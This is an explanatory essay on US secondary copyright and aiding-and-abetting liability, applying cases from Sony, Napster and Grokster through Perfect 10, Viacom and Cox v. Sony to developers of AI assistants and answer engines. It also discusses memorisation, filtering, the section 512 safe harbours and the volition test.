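# Secondary liability and AI assistants: when a developer answers for what users do

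## What secondary liability is and where an AI assistant fits

Secondary liability is legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits. Most liability is direct, meaning that the person who copies a film or injures a pedestrian is responsible for that act. Courts sometimes also hold a second party responsible for helping with the act, encouraging it, or profiting from it when they could have stopped it.

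Technology companies have faced this kind of claim for decades because they sell products that millions of people use and some use unlawfully, such as video recorders, file-sharing programs and internet connections. The claims now also reach developers of AI assistants and generators, such as OpenAI and Google, which train models to produce text, images or video in response to a user's request, or prompt. When a user gets something unlawful out of such a model, the person harmed could sue the user. But users are numerous and hard to find, and few could pay much, while the developer is a single company that is easy to find and has a great deal of money.

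Much of the law on secondary liability comes from American copyright cases. The US Copyright Act gives an author exclusive rights to copy, adapt, distribute and perform a work, and anyone who does these things without permission is a direct infringer. The Act contains no express rule about people who help infringers. Federal courts developed those rules from the common law (law that judges build up case by case) and from analogies with patent law, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026).

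*Gershwin Publishing Corporation v. Columbia Artists Management, Inc.* (1971), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers New York, supplied the standard wording. The case arose from a January 1965 concert in Port Washington, New York, where artists performed "Bess, You Is My Woman Now" without permission from the song's publisher. Everyone agreed that the performers and the local concert association had infringed. The performers' agency, Columbia Artists Management, said that it had not performed anything, but it had organised the association, helped to plan the season, sold it the printed programmes and taken a cut of the artists' fees. It had also deliberately made no effort to clear the copyrights, because it considered that someone else's responsibility. The court held the agency liable on two separate grounds, contributory infringement and vicarious liability,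 with damages of $250.

### The four doctrines

The Second Circuit defined a contributory infringer as a party who "with knowledge of the infringing activity, induces, causes or materially contributes to" another's infringement. A plaintiff therefore had to prove both knowledge and some real contribution. Actual knowledge was not required, since reason to know could be enough. The court's example was an earlier case over pirated records, in which an advertising agency, a radio station that ran the advertisements and a firm that shipped the records could all be liable if they had "knowledge, or reason to know" what the records were. On contribution, the court offered little more than a footnote saying that quantity alone is not decisive and that a court has to look at the party's function in the whole process. Ben Anderson, in a New York University law journal note on AI platforms, still calls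 the meaning of "material" an open question in many cases.

In March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed this doctrine in *Cox v. Sony*. A service provider is now liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A plaintiff can prove that intent by showing that the provider induced infringement or that the service was tailored to it, meaning the service has no substantial lawful use. The older formula is still needed to follow the AI cases, because plaintiffs such as The New York Times, in its suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, framed their claims to fit it.

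Inducement is the active encouragement of infringement. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, traces it to a 1911 case about a short film of the novel *Ben Hur*. The producer only sold the film to distributors, and theatres infringed by showing it, but the producer lost because it had advertised the film for that use. The Supreme Court stated the rule generally in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios v. Grokster* (2005), a case about file-sharing software. Under that rule, a company that supplies a product in order to encourage people to infringe copyright with it must answer for the infringement its customers then commit. The plaintiff has to prove that the company distributed a device suitable for infringement, that it intended infringement to happen, and that people who received the device did infringe. Advertising an infringing use or giving instructions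 for it is evidence of intent. Knowing that customers infringe is not enough, and ordinary technical support or product updates alone do not make a seller liable.

A party can be vicariously liable without knowing about the infringement. The doctrine grew out of the rule that employers answer for their employees, and it requires both the right and ability to supervise the infringing activity and a direct financial interest in it. The standard example is H. L. Green, a department store that let an outside firm run its record counter, where the firm sold pirated records. The store was liable, even without knowing that the records were pirated, because it had kept the right to supervise and took a percentage of sales as rent. Control can also be informal. In the concert case, the agency had no formal power over the association or the artists, but the association depended on the agency's direction,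 and the agency was in a position to police them.

The financial element is harder for plaintiffs to prove against internet companies. In the Cox litigation, the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the vicarious claim. It reasoned that Cox did not profit directly from its subscribers' infringement because it charged them a flat monthly fee whatever they did online.

Aiding and abetting is the general version of the idea and applies well beyond copyright, in both civil and criminal law. The usual statement of the civil rule comes from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), which the U.S. Supreme Court used as its starting point in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). Bernard Welch, a serial burglar, killed Michael Halberstam during a break-in. Halberstam's estate sued Welch's partner, Linda Hamilton, who had kept the books for the sale of the stolen goods. She was not at the scene and may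 not have known of the killing, but the court held her liable because it was a foreseeable result of burglaries she had knowingly helped Welch profit from.

Aiding and abetting, as set out in *Halberstam v. Welch*, has three elements. The person the defendant helps must commit a wrongful act that causes an injury. The defendant must be generally aware, while helping, that they are playing a role in something unlawful. And the help must be both knowing and substantial. To decide whether the help was substantial, the court weighed six factors: the nature of the act, the amount of help, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relationship with the wrongdoer, the defendant's state of mind, and how long the help lasted. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a case against social media companies, the Supreme Court summarized the test as conscious and culpable participation in the wrong.

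### From "should have known" to purpose

Except for vicarious liability, these doctrines depend on what the defendant knew or wanted. Lawyers rank these states of mind, and much of the argument about AI developers is over which one applies.

The lowest mental state is negligence, where the defendant should have known of a risk but did not. Constructive knowledge, which courts attribute to a party that had reason to know, belongs near this end. Recklessness is next, where the defendant knows of a substantial and unjustified risk. Wilful blindness ranks above recklessness, and actual knowledge, meaning awareness of the fact, ranks above wilful blindness. The highest is purpose, where the defendant wants the wrong to happen.

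Wilful blindness is the hardest of these to define. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). SEB, a French company, had a US patent on a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him that the design was a copy. The lawyer missed SEB's patent, and Pentalpha sold its fryers to Sunbeam, an American competitor of SEB. Sunbeam resold them in the United States under its own trademarks.

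The Supreme Court held that a company induces patent infringement only if it knows that the acts it encourages infringe, but that wilful blindness can substitute for this knowledge. To be wilfully blind, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The lower court had asked only for "deliberate indifference to a known risk". The Justices found this too weak because it required neither a high probability nor any action to stay ignorant. Pentalpha still lost, because the Court could see no reason for it to keep the lawyer uninformed except to be able to deny knowledge later. Wilful blindness came from criminal law, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement*, the Court had never before applied it to a civil patent claim.

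Suppose a model sometimes reproduces newspaper articles word for word, which engineers call memorisation. The developer is negligent if it never thought to test for this when any careful company would have. It looks reckless if its testers report a serious risk and it releases the model anyway without good reason. It is wilfully blind if its managers are fairly sure that the model does this and order the testing stopped so that nobody can confirm it. Once a newspaper sends in examples and an engineer reproduces them, the developer has actual knowledge. It acts with purpose if it wants readers to get their articles this way.

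The top two grades can overlap. Under a traditional principle of tort law (the law of civil wrongs), a person who acts knowing that a result is substantially certain counts as having intended it. Justice Sotomayor relied on this principle in a separate opinion in *Cox*, giving the example of someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody.

A company can be certain that some of its users infringe without knowing which ones. Before *Cox*, the federal appeals courts disagreed over how much knowledge liability required. According to the Columbia law journal article *Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026), the Second and Tenth Circuits required actual knowledge plus some affirmative act, the Ninth accepted reason to know combined with a failure to take simple measures, and the Fourth required knowledge specific enough for the company to act on.

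### From developer to user to output

An AI assistant reaches its user through several steps, and the developer has some control at nearly all of them. The developer collects training data, trains the model on it, runs the model in a data centre and offers it through a website or app. It usually adds system instructions, a standing text that the model receives along with the user's prompt. The user opens an account and sends a prompt to the data centre, where the model produces an output that is sent back. The user can then read, delete or publish the text without the developer's involvement.

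A company that sold video recorders did not see what its customers did at home. Cox, an internet provider, knew which account went with which internet address, but not who in a household or coffee shop was using it. The developer of a hosted assistant handles both the prompt and the output, and can keep logs of them. As Anderson describes, the developer can also intervene. It can remove duplicate copies of a work from the training data, since repetition makes memorisation more likely. It can block or rewrite a risky prompt, screen an output before the user sees it, and pay people to attack the model in search of weaknesses ("red-teaming"). It can also change the system instructions in an afternoon and close accounts.

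The Columbia article concludes from this sort of control that AI companies are uniquely placed to prevent infringement, and gives the example that a model cannot quote a book that has been removed from its training data. The example is a bit too simple, because passages from a well-known book also appear in reviews and on fan sites, and an assistant with a search tool can fetch text that was never in its training data. Still, the general point holds, and it is the main reason comparisons between AI developers and internet providers are limited.

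This holds at least for hosted models. Some developers release models that people can download and run on their own machines. These developers have no logs and no accounts to close, so their position is closer to that of the company that sold video recorders. Anderson, writing before *Cox*, saw an awkward incentive here, because a continuing relationship with users lets a developer make its model safer but also exposes it to liability for what those users do. *Cox* has eased that worry for contributory infringement, but it did not decide anything about vicarious liability, where control is still one of the two requirements.

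### Someone else has to have done wrong

The four doctrines apply only if someone other than the developer has committed the underlying wrong. If a user's copying is lawful, for example because it is fair use (the American exception for certain unlicensed uses), the developer is not secondarily liable for it, however much it knew.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit over Meta's LLaMA models, the plaintiffs at first claimed that every output of the models was an infringing adaptation of the books used in training. If that had been right, every user request would have produced the underlying wrong that secondary liability requires. The court dismissed the claim.

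The condition can also fail because the developer did the act itself. A company that copies books to train a model has made those copies, so an author who objects has a direct claim and does not need any of these doctrines. Outputs are harder to classify, because the user typed the prompt but the developer's computers produced the copy. American courts ask whose volitional conduct made the copy, meaning whose act caused it rather than who owned the machine. Anderson thinks it unlikely that developers meet that test. If courts disagree, a developer would be liable as a direct infringer even for an innocent copy, and its state of mind would not matter to liability.

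### One article, four doctrines

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant for the full text of a paywalled newspaper article. The assistant produces it, and the user posts it on a public forum.

A court would start with the underlying wrong. The posting is the user's own act, and it infringes unless the user has a defence such as fair use. The court would face the volition question again for the copy that appeared on the user's screen a minute earlier. It would also consider where the text came from, since the developer's involvement differs between a model that had memorised the article and a search tool that fetched it from another site.

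Under the *Gershwin* formula, the newspaper would have to show that the developer had the required knowledge. That could mean knowing that this user meant to post this article, that the model could reproduce this newspaper's work, or just that such things happen. A letter from the newspaper with examples attached would matter a great deal. The newspaper would also have to show contribution. The model supplied every word of the text, but the user alone took the separate step of posting it, and the newspaper would need to connect the two.

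Evidence of inducement would come from the company's advertisements, help pages, replies to customers and internal emails. A slogan about reading anything for free would be strong evidence. The system instructions might matter too, because the developer acts deliberately when it instructs the assistant to supply full articles on request, or to refuse. The absence of any filter could add weight, as it did in *Grokster*, where the Court had plenty of other evidence of intent.

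For the vicarious claim, the newspaper would not need to show that the developer knew about the infringement, only that it could control the infringement and profited from it. The developer can close the user's account, but by then the article is out, so control may depend on whether it could have caught the output in the second before the user saw it. The developer must also have earned something from this particular infringement, and a flat subscription resembles Cox's monthly fee. The newspaper would have a stronger argument if the developer charged by the amount of text produced, or attracted subscribers because they could get round paywalls.

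Aiding and abetting may not be available for copyright infringement, since the majority in *Cox* limited contributory copyright liability to inducement and services tailored to infringement, over the objection of Justices Sotomayor and Jackson. If the user had instead used the text for a fraud, a court would ask, under *Halberstam*, whether the developer was generally aware of its role in something unlawful and whether its help was knowing and substantial. The six factors for judging whether help was substantial are easy to apply to a burglar's bookkeeper, but it is much less clear how to apply them to a reply that took a few seconds and that no employee read.

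## Video recorders and file sharing: Sony, Napster and Grokster

The later cases start from *Kalem Co. v. Harper Brothers* (1911), which concerned an unlicensed film of *Ben Hur*. Kalem had sold the film but never shown it. Justice Holmes held the company liable because it had "not only expected but invoked by advertisement" the infringing use, and because showing the story was the film's obvious purpose. He reasoned that if this did not count as contributing to the infringement, only taking part in the show itself would. Kalem had both advertised an infringing use and made the infringing film.

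### Sony and the video recorder

In 1976 Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder. Its built-in tuner let owners record one channel while watching another, and its timer let them record while they were out. The studios objected that owners were copying their films and programmes off the air. They sought money from Sony and an order to stop sales or force Sony to build a machine that could not record copyrighted broadcasts. They also named one owner, William Griffiths, as a defendant, but he was a client of their own law firm and they asked for nothing from him. He testified that he would have erased his copies of some Universal programmes if the studios' lawyers had not asked him to keep them.

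Both sides surveyed several hundred video recorder owners in 1978. Most used the machine mainly for "time-shifting", recording a programme to watch once later and then erase. In the studios' own survey, 75.4% of owners did this at least half the time. A substantial number had also built up libraries of tapes. The trial judge ruled for Sony, but the federal appeals court reversed, reasoning that people bought recorders mainly to copy television and that virtually all television was under copyright.

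The Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984). Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, found that in earlier cases where courts had held a second party liable for copying, that party had a continuing relationship with the infringer and could control what happened, as a dance hall could control the band it hired. Sony's only contact with its customers came at the moment of sale, so the studios' claim had to rest on constructive knowledge that some buyers would copy unlawfully. No copyright precedent supported liability on that basis.

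Stevens then turned to patent law, which he thought was the closest analogy. The US Patent Act makes it unlawful to sell a component knowing that it is specially made for infringing a patent, but exempts a "staple article", an ordinary product suitable for substantial lawful use. Without that exemption, patent holders could control the sale of goods their patents do not cover, just because some customers use them to infringe. Stevens saw the same danger in copyright. In his view, the studios' request for an injunction or a royalty amounted to claiming the exclusive right to distribute video recorders, and he wrote that it would be extraordinary if the Copyright Act gave copyright owners that right.

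The test that came out of this comparison is easy for a seller to pass. Selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if people widely use the product for legitimate purposes, or even if it is merely "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Court declined to say how much lawful use is enough, because it thought home time-shifting met the test however it was read.

First, many copyright owners did not mind home recording. Sports made up 7.3% of all recording, and the professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey leagues testified that they had no objection. A Los Angeles educational station published a guide to 107 programmes and allowed some home taping of 62 of them. Fred Rogers, whose children's programme reached more than three million families a day, called home recording a real service to families. The two studios together owned well under 10% of television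 programming, so a victory for them would have affected everyone who made or watched the rest. Second, the Court held that even unauthorised time-shifting was fair use, because the studios had not shown that it harmed them.

A general AI assistant resembles the Betamax in its range of uses. People use assistants to draft letters, write code and get explanations, and a developer could prove lawful uses more easily than Sony did. The main difference is that Sony's contact with its customers ended at the sale, while the developer of a hosted assistant stays in contact with users through every prompt. Sony also supplied none of the programmes its customers copied, an important point for AI that the last part of this section discusses.

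### Napster and the central index

Napster was a free service that let people copy music from each other's computers. A user registered, installed Napster's software and put song files in a designated folder. The software sent the names of the files to Napster's servers, but the songs stayed on the user's computer. When someone searched for a song or an artist, a Napster server searched its index of file names and returned a list of matches from users who were online. If the person picked a file, the server sent the internet address of the computer that held it, and the person's computer copied the file directly from that one.

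The record companies sued Napster, and the trial judge granted a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is going on. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided in *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001) that the companies were likely to win. As much as 87% of the files on the service may have been under copyright, and the record companies may have controlled more than 70%.

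Napster relied on *Sony* to argue that some users were only "space-shifting", downloading songs they already owned on CD, much as Betamax owners recorded programmes to watch later. The court rejected the comparison because a tape of a broadcast stayed in the owner's home, while a song listed on Napster became available to millions of other people. Napster also relied on *Sony* to argue that its system had lawful uses, and the court partly agreed. It criticised the trial judge for counting only current uses, although the test in *Sony* was what a product was capable of, and it refused to infer that Napster knew about infringement merely because its technology allowed it.

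Napster lost on this point because it had more specific knowledge. The Recording Industry Association of America had notified it of more than 12,000 infringing files, and some were still available afterwards. In one document, co-founder Sean Parker mentioned a need to stay ignorant of who the users were, "since they are exchanging pirated music". Executives had downloaded copyrighted songs themselves, and the company had promoted the site with screenshots listing infringing files.

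The court concluded from this that a computer system operator who learns of specific infringing material on its system and fails to remove it both knows of the infringement and contributes to it. Without such specific information, an operator is not liable just because its system lets people exchange copyrighted material. The court took the idea from *Netcom*, a 1995 case about an online bulletin board, in which the judge had expected the copyright owner to supply documentation showing likely infringement. Under this rule, a letter that identifies an infringing file creates a duty to act.

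The court went further on vicarious liability, holding that the *Sony* defence does not apply to it. Napster reserved the right to close any account for any reason, and the court said that a company with such a right must use it to the fullest to escape liability. It found that Napster had a direct financial interest in the infringement even though the service was free, because its future revenue depended on attracting more users, and more music attracted them. EFF (2001), a digital rights group, highlighted the court's statement that Napster "bears the burden of policing the system", within the system's limits.

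A hosted assistant looks more like Napster than the Betamax in this respect, and its developer sees more than Napster did. Napster's servers read only file names, which users typed and sometimes misspelled, while an assistant's servers process every answer in full.

But acting on a notice is harder for the developer than it was for Napster, which could delete an entry from its index or block the user who offered the file. A trained model has no list of articles to delete from, so the developer would have to screen answers for the text or retrain the model. It would also have to decide how closely an answer must match the article to count as the same text. And Napster's songs came from other users' computers, whereas an assistant can produce a passage with no other user involved.

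The duty to act on notice is also much weaker in the United States since *Cox v. Sony* (which involved a different Sony business). In that case, the Supreme Court treated *Sony* and *Grokster* as the outer limit of contributory liability.

### Software without an index

Napster was liable because it ran the index. In *Peer-to-Peer and Indirect Liability*, Wendy Seltzer describes how decentralised programs, which had no central index, quickly appeared after the injunction to serve the same users. She leaves open whether their developers were encouraging infringement or sensibly managing legal risk.

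Two of these programs reached the Supreme Court. Grokster's software used a system called FastTrack, which made some users' computers into "supernodes" that kept temporary indexes of files on nearby machines. When a supernode received a request, it searched its index and sometimes passed the request to other supernodes. The searcher's computer then downloaded the file straight from the machine that held it. StreamCast's program, Morpheus, used a system called Gnutella, and some versions had no index. In those versions, each computer passed the request to others until some of them answered. Neither system sent searches or files through the company's own servers.

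The design protected Grokster and StreamCast from liability at first. Under the Ninth Circuit's reading of *Sony*, a company whose product had substantial lawful uses was liable only if it knew of specific infringement while contributing to it and failed to act. Grokster and StreamCast could not see which files people were copying, or when. The record companies and film studios told them about eight million infringing files, but these notices did not make them liable because they had no index from which to remove the files. The court also found that they contributed nothing material beyond the software and had no practical way to supervise its users. According to the Congressional Research Service, this was the first music piracy case in which a court had shielded file-sharing software companies.

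AI developers make a similar choice when they decide whether to host a model and keep logs of its use, or release it for download. Developers can have ordinary reasons to release a model, including research and privacy, just as file-sharing companies had ordinary reasons to avoid central servers, which are expensive and can fail. A court therefore could not infer much from the design alone. Evidence that the developer chose it to avoid learning about infringement would carry more weight, as Parker's document did in Napster's case.

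### Grokster and the evidence of intent

All nine Justices voted in 2005 to overturn the Ninth Circuit's decision. Justice Souter, writing for the Court in *Grokster*, thought the lower court had read *Sony* much too broadly. As he read it, *Sony* lets a court presume that a seller meant customers to infringe if the product is good for nothing else. If the product has substantial lawful uses, a court may not presume this from the sale alone, even when the seller knows that some customers will break the law. But *Sony* did not require courts to ignore direct evidence of the seller's intent.

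There was plenty of such evidence, and the scale of the copying was enormous. People had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the software and shared billions of files every month. The plaintiffs' statistician found that nearly 90% of the files available on FastTrack were copyrighted works, and the companies conceded that most downloads infringed. Souter found three features of the evidence especially telling.

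The first was that both companies set out to attract former Napster users. StreamCast gave away a Napster-compatible program called OpenNap, partly to collect Napster users' email addresses and promote Morpheus to them. An executive wrote that if a court shut Napster down, StreamCast would be ready to "capture the flood" of Napster's 32 million users. The company prepared advertisements calling its software the "#1 alternative to Napster", and its chief technology officer said the goal was to "get in trouble with the law and get sued" for the publicity. The evidence against Grokster was thinner. Its name apparently derived from Napster, it had its own version of OpenNap called Swaptor, and it put codes in its website so that people searching for "Napster" would find it.

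It was unclear whether StreamCast had ever published some of these advertisements, and the Court did not think this mattered. An advertisement is useful in such a case mainly because it reveals the company's purpose, and an unpublished draft can do that too. Both companies had also answered emails from users who wanted help playing films that they had downloaded. (Grokster's founder said that he often did not read these emails fully.)

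Second, neither company had tried to develop filters or any other means of reducing infringement. StreamCast had turned down another company's offer to help monitor it, and had blocked the internet addresses of organisations it suspected of monitoring. The Ninth Circuit had considered the lack of filters irrelevant, because the companies had no duty to police their users. Souter thought their absence underscored the companies' intent.

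The third was how they made money. The software was free, and both companies sold advertising that appeared while people used it. Revenue therefore grew with use, and most use was infringing. Souter noted that users who want the latest hits far outnumber those who want a free copy of the *Decameron*.

The Court said that neither the failure to act against infringement nor the advertising revenue would have been enough alone to make the companies liable. A footnote explains that, without other evidence of intent, a court could not hold a company liable merely for failing to take steps against infringement if its product had substantial lawful uses. Otherwise *Sony* would offer little protection, since any seller could be sued for not building a safer product. Only the first kind of evidence showed purpose directly, and the other two strengthened it.

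*Grokster* left open how much lawful use a product needs for *Sony* to protect it. Soon after the decision, Law Journal Newsletters' *MGM v. Grokster Inducement Theory Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2005) pointed out that the Court had relied on inducement instead of clarifying this. Six Justices addressed the question in two separate opinions and split evenly. Justice Ginsburg, joined by two colleagues, thought the companies had offered little beyond anecdotes about lawful use. She wrote that even a large number of lawful copies might not count as substantial if infringing copies far outnumbered them. She also objected that the lower courts had not clearly separated the uses of these two programs from the uses of file sharing in general.

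Justice Breyer, also joined by two colleagues, calculated that about 9% of Betamax recordings were of the authorised kind the Court relied on in 1984. About 10% of the files on Grokster's network were apparently lawful, so he thought Grokster passed the 1984 test too, especially as lawful file sharing was likely to grow. He worried that a stricter test would make inventors defend their business plans in court, with damages of up to $30,000 per work if they guessed wrong.

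This disagreement would hardly affect a general assistant, which would pass either version of the test. It could matter for a narrower product, such as an image generator that people use mostly to make pictures of famous cartoon characters. On Ginsburg's approach, a court would look at how people use that generator, and the developer could not rely on the many legitimate uses of image generation in general.

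Seltzer reports that when the case went back to the trial court, the judge found that StreamCast had induced infringement.

An AI developer that charges by use or sells advertising earns more from every use, including the infringing ones, as Grokster did. But so do many ordinary businesses, which is presumably why the Court gave this factor little weight on its own. A developer that hosts its model could filter far more easily than Grokster could, so a judge might treat a decision not to filter as stronger evidence of intent. But the Grokster footnote still protects the developer if there is no other evidence of intent. The biggest difference is that a general assistant did not grow by courting the customers of a notorious piracy service. Plaintiffs looking for comparable evidence have turned to advertising, and film studios have based claims against AI companies on it.

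### Is a general assistant a Betamax?

There are good arguments for treating an AI assistant like Sony's video recorder. If the lawful recordings that Breyer put at about 9% helped to protect Sony, an assistant with mostly lawful uses should be safe too. Stevens's worry about monopoly also applies. If a newspaper could stop the sale of an assistant because some users extract the newspaper's articles from it, the newspaper would control a product that people use mostly for other things, and that other publishers might want on the market.

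The usual reply is that a Betamax holds no works when it is sold. Whatever the owner recorded came from a broadcast that viewers could already watch free. A model's developer has already trained it on books and articles, and it can sometimes reproduce passages from them, so a user can get a text out of it that the user never had. (How often models do this is a question for measurement, which a later section covers.)

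*Sony* itself supports this reply. The studios had relied heavily on the *Ben Hur* case, and Stevens answered that Kalem "supplied the work itself", whereas Sony supplied only a machine and the studios supplied the programmes. A developer whose model reproduces an article from memory supplies the work, as Kalem did.

Still, it does not completely defeat the comparison, because Kalem's film had only one use and Kalem had advertised that use. The Court has never had to decide what happens when a product with many lawful uses also contains some of the works that people might copy with it. The reply may also support a claim of direct infringement. The Betamax defence would not help against that claim, since it protects sellers only from liability for what their customers do.

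How closely an assistant resembles a Betamax depends largely on where the text came from. If a user pastes in an article and asks for a clean copy without the advertisements, the user has supplied the work, and the assistant is doing roughly what a Betamax did. If the user gives only a headline and the model produces the article from its training, the resemblance is much weaker. The same assistant can do both, so a court would need to know which kind of copying the newspaper was complaining about.

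## Search engines and answer engines: Perfect 10, Google and Perplexity

A search engine copies some of what it finds and only links to the rest. American courts treated copying and linking separately in a case about Google's image search, and the distinction is useful for analyzing AI products that search the web and write an answer from the results.

Perfect 10 sold monthly subscriptions to a website of nude photographs, and another company sold smaller versions of the photographs for mobile phones. Other websites posted the photographs without permission, and Google's software indexed those sites. Perfect 10 began sending notices to Google in May 2001 and sued in November 2004. It also sued Amazon, which passed its own users' searches on to Google, so the Ninth Circuit's 2007 decision on appeal is called *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Amazon.com, Inc.*

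### The thumbnail and the link

Google Image Search showed its results as thumbnails, low-resolution copies that Google kept on its own servers. When a user clicked on one, Google's page gave the browser the address of the full-size photograph. The browser fetched the photograph from the website that had posted it and displayed it below Google's text, so the user seemed to be looking at a single page.

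The trial judge had asked whose computer stored the image and sent it to the user, and the Ninth Circuit approved this "server test". Google stored and sent the thumbnails, so it was displaying them, which only a copyright owner may do. Google had no copy of the full-size photographs and supplied only their addresses, which the court held was at most help with someone else's infringement. Perfect 10 objected that users would think the photographs came from Google. The court answered that copyright law, unlike trademark law, does not protect owners against such confusion.

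The court still thought Google would probably win on the thumbnails because they were probably fair use. Google used them to help people find things, a very different purpose from Perfect 10's, and a thumbnail did not replace the full-size photograph. It might have replaced the small versions for phones, but the trial judge had not found that anyone used Google's thumbnails that way.

An answer engine searches the web and writes a reply from what it finds, usually with links to its sources. The text of the reply comes from the company's own servers, as Google's thumbnails did. Under the server test, the company displays that text itself, so if the text copies an article, the company needs a defence such as fair use. It may have a harder time than Google did, because a thumbnail sent people on to the photograph, while a reply that contains most of an article gives the reader little reason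 to visit the publisher.

### "Simple measures"

To hold Google liable for its links, Perfect 10 first had to identify a direct infringer. It had no evidence that Google's users had saved full-size copies, and the court thought the temporary copies their browsers made automatically were fair use. That left the websites that had posted the photographs, and Google did not dispute that those sites infringed.

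The trial judge rejected the contributory claim because Google had not promoted the infringing sites or sent them much revenue. The Ninth Circuit rejected this test, reasoning that Google helped those sites reach a worldwide audience and that it made no difference that lawful sites got the same help. The court held that the operator of a computer system can be liable if it actually knows that specific infringing material is available through the system, could take "simple measures" to prevent further damage, and continues to provide access.

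The knowledge requirement came from *Napster*, and the phrase about simple measures came from *Netcom*, a 1995 case. A former Scientology minister had posted the church's writings on a bulletin board that Netcom connected to the internet. The judge thought Netcom could be liable if it knew, or should have known, about the infringing message and failed to cancel it.

The Ninth Circuit also had to reconcile its rule with *Grokster*, where the Supreme Court had made intent central two years earlier. It relied on the tort principle that people intend the results they are substantially certain their acts will cause, which Justice Sotomayor later used in *Cox v. Sony*. On this reasoning, a search engine operator that knows about particular infringing photographs and keeps leading people to them intends the infringement. *Cox*, discussed in the next section, leaves little room for inferring intent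 from knowledge in this way.

The rule did not impose a general duty to prevent infringement. The court said that Google could not be liable merely because its design made infringement easier, or because it had not built software to avoid infringing images automatically. The court sent the claim back to the trial judge without deciding whether Google had broken the rule, because the two companies disagreed about whether Perfect 10's notices were adequate, how Google had responded, and whether Google had any practical way to block the photographs.

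The vicarious claim failed because Google could not control the infringing sites. It could expel those that belonged to its advertising programme, AdSense, but they could go on posting the photographs. Its software also could not compare every image on the internet with every copyrighted image. Napster, in contrast, could block people from the system they were using to copy.

In July 2007 the Ninth Circuit rejected a more ambitious claim in *Perfect 10 v. Visa*. Perfect 10 had sued Visa, MasterCard and several payment processors because they continued to handle payments to infringing websites after it had complained. The court upheld the dismissal by two votes to one. It reasoned that Google's search engine helped people find the infringing photographs, whereas the card companies only made it easier for the websites to profit from them. The photographs never passed through the payment system,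 and the websites could have gone on displaying them without it. Judge Alex Kozinski dissented, arguing that helping people pay for infringing photographs assisted infringement at least as much as helping people find them.

A bank that handles subscriptions to an AI service is probably too remote as well. The company that runs the model is far less remote, since it is closer to any copying than Google was to the full-size photographs. It can also take some fairly simple measures. An answer engine, for example, can drop a page from its index when a publisher complains, though this would not help if the model had also memorised the article.

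### Section 512

Google also relied on a statutory defence, section 512 of the Copyright Act, which the Ninth Circuit left for the trial judge to consider. Congress added the section in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Its four safe harbours cover companies that provide internet access, keep temporary copies of other people's pages, host material for users, or offer search tools and links. A company that qualifies pays no damages, and courts can issue only narrow orders against it.

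All four require the company to have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers. Hosts and search engines must also operate notice and takedown, which means promptly removing or blocking access to infringing material when the copyright owner sends a notice identifying it. Even without a notice, the company must act if it has actual knowledge that material is infringing or is aware of facts that make the infringement apparent, which lawyers call "red flag" knowledge. It also must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. As Ochoa explains, courts have held that control means more than being able to remove material, because every company that complies with takedown notices can do that.

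In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), the Second Circuit considered how specific a company's knowledge of infringement must be. Viacom, which owned television channels and a film studio, argued that YouTube's managers knew the site was full of unauthorised clips. It cited YouTube's own surveys, which estimated that 75 to 80% of the videos people streamed contained copyrighted material. The court held that this kind of general awareness was not enough for YouTube to lose the safe harbour. A company that learns of infringing material must remove it quickly, and it can only do that if it knows which material to remove.

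The court read the "red flag" condition in the same way. A company has red flag knowledge only if it was aware of facts that would have made a specific infringement obvious to a reasonable person, so suspecting that the site contains a lot of piracy is not enough. Wilful blindness to specific infringements can still count as knowledge. Ochoa gives another reason to require knowledge of specific items. Section 512 does not require companies to monitor their services or look for signs of infringement, and they would have to do both if they had to act on general knowledge.

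### Nothing to take down

An AI developer could easily meet several of these conditions by publishing a policy on repeat infringers, closing their accounts and appointing someone to receive notices. But its main activity, producing text, does not fall under any of the four safe harbours.

The safe harbour for hosting covers material that a company stores at a user's direction. That fits a pirated book that a user uploads for the assistant to summarise, but no user uploaded the paragraph that the model writes in reply. A developer could argue that it stores a saved conversation for the user, but it would still have to explain why text its own model produced should count as the user's material. The safe harbour for search tools could protect the links in an answer, and perhaps a company that only provides links, but it does not cover the text around them. The safe harbour for internet access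 requires that the company neither select nor alter what it transmits, and a model that writes a reply does both.

Internet access providers do not have to operate notice and takedown because, as Ochoa points out, the infringement is already over when they hear about it. A reply in a private chat is similar, since the user has read it by the time a publisher complains. A developer could still respond usefully by filtering future replies, but section 512 has no procedure for that, since it deals with material that stays at some location until someone removes it.

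Falling outside the safe harbours does not make a developer liable. Under section 512, failing to qualify cannot count against a company's other defences, so the developer's liability depends on ordinary copyright law. A court would then have to decide who made the copy.

### Whose act makes the copy

Even an innocent copy is a direct infringement of copyright. If courts had applied this rule literally to computers, almost everyone on the internet would have been an infringer, because machines copy every message many times as they pass it on. The judge in *Netcom* therefore required some element of volition or causation. Netcom's computers had copied the Scientology writings automatically after the former minister posted them, so the judge held that Netcom had not directly infringed. Despite its name, the volition test does not depend on whether the defendant wanted the copy to exist.

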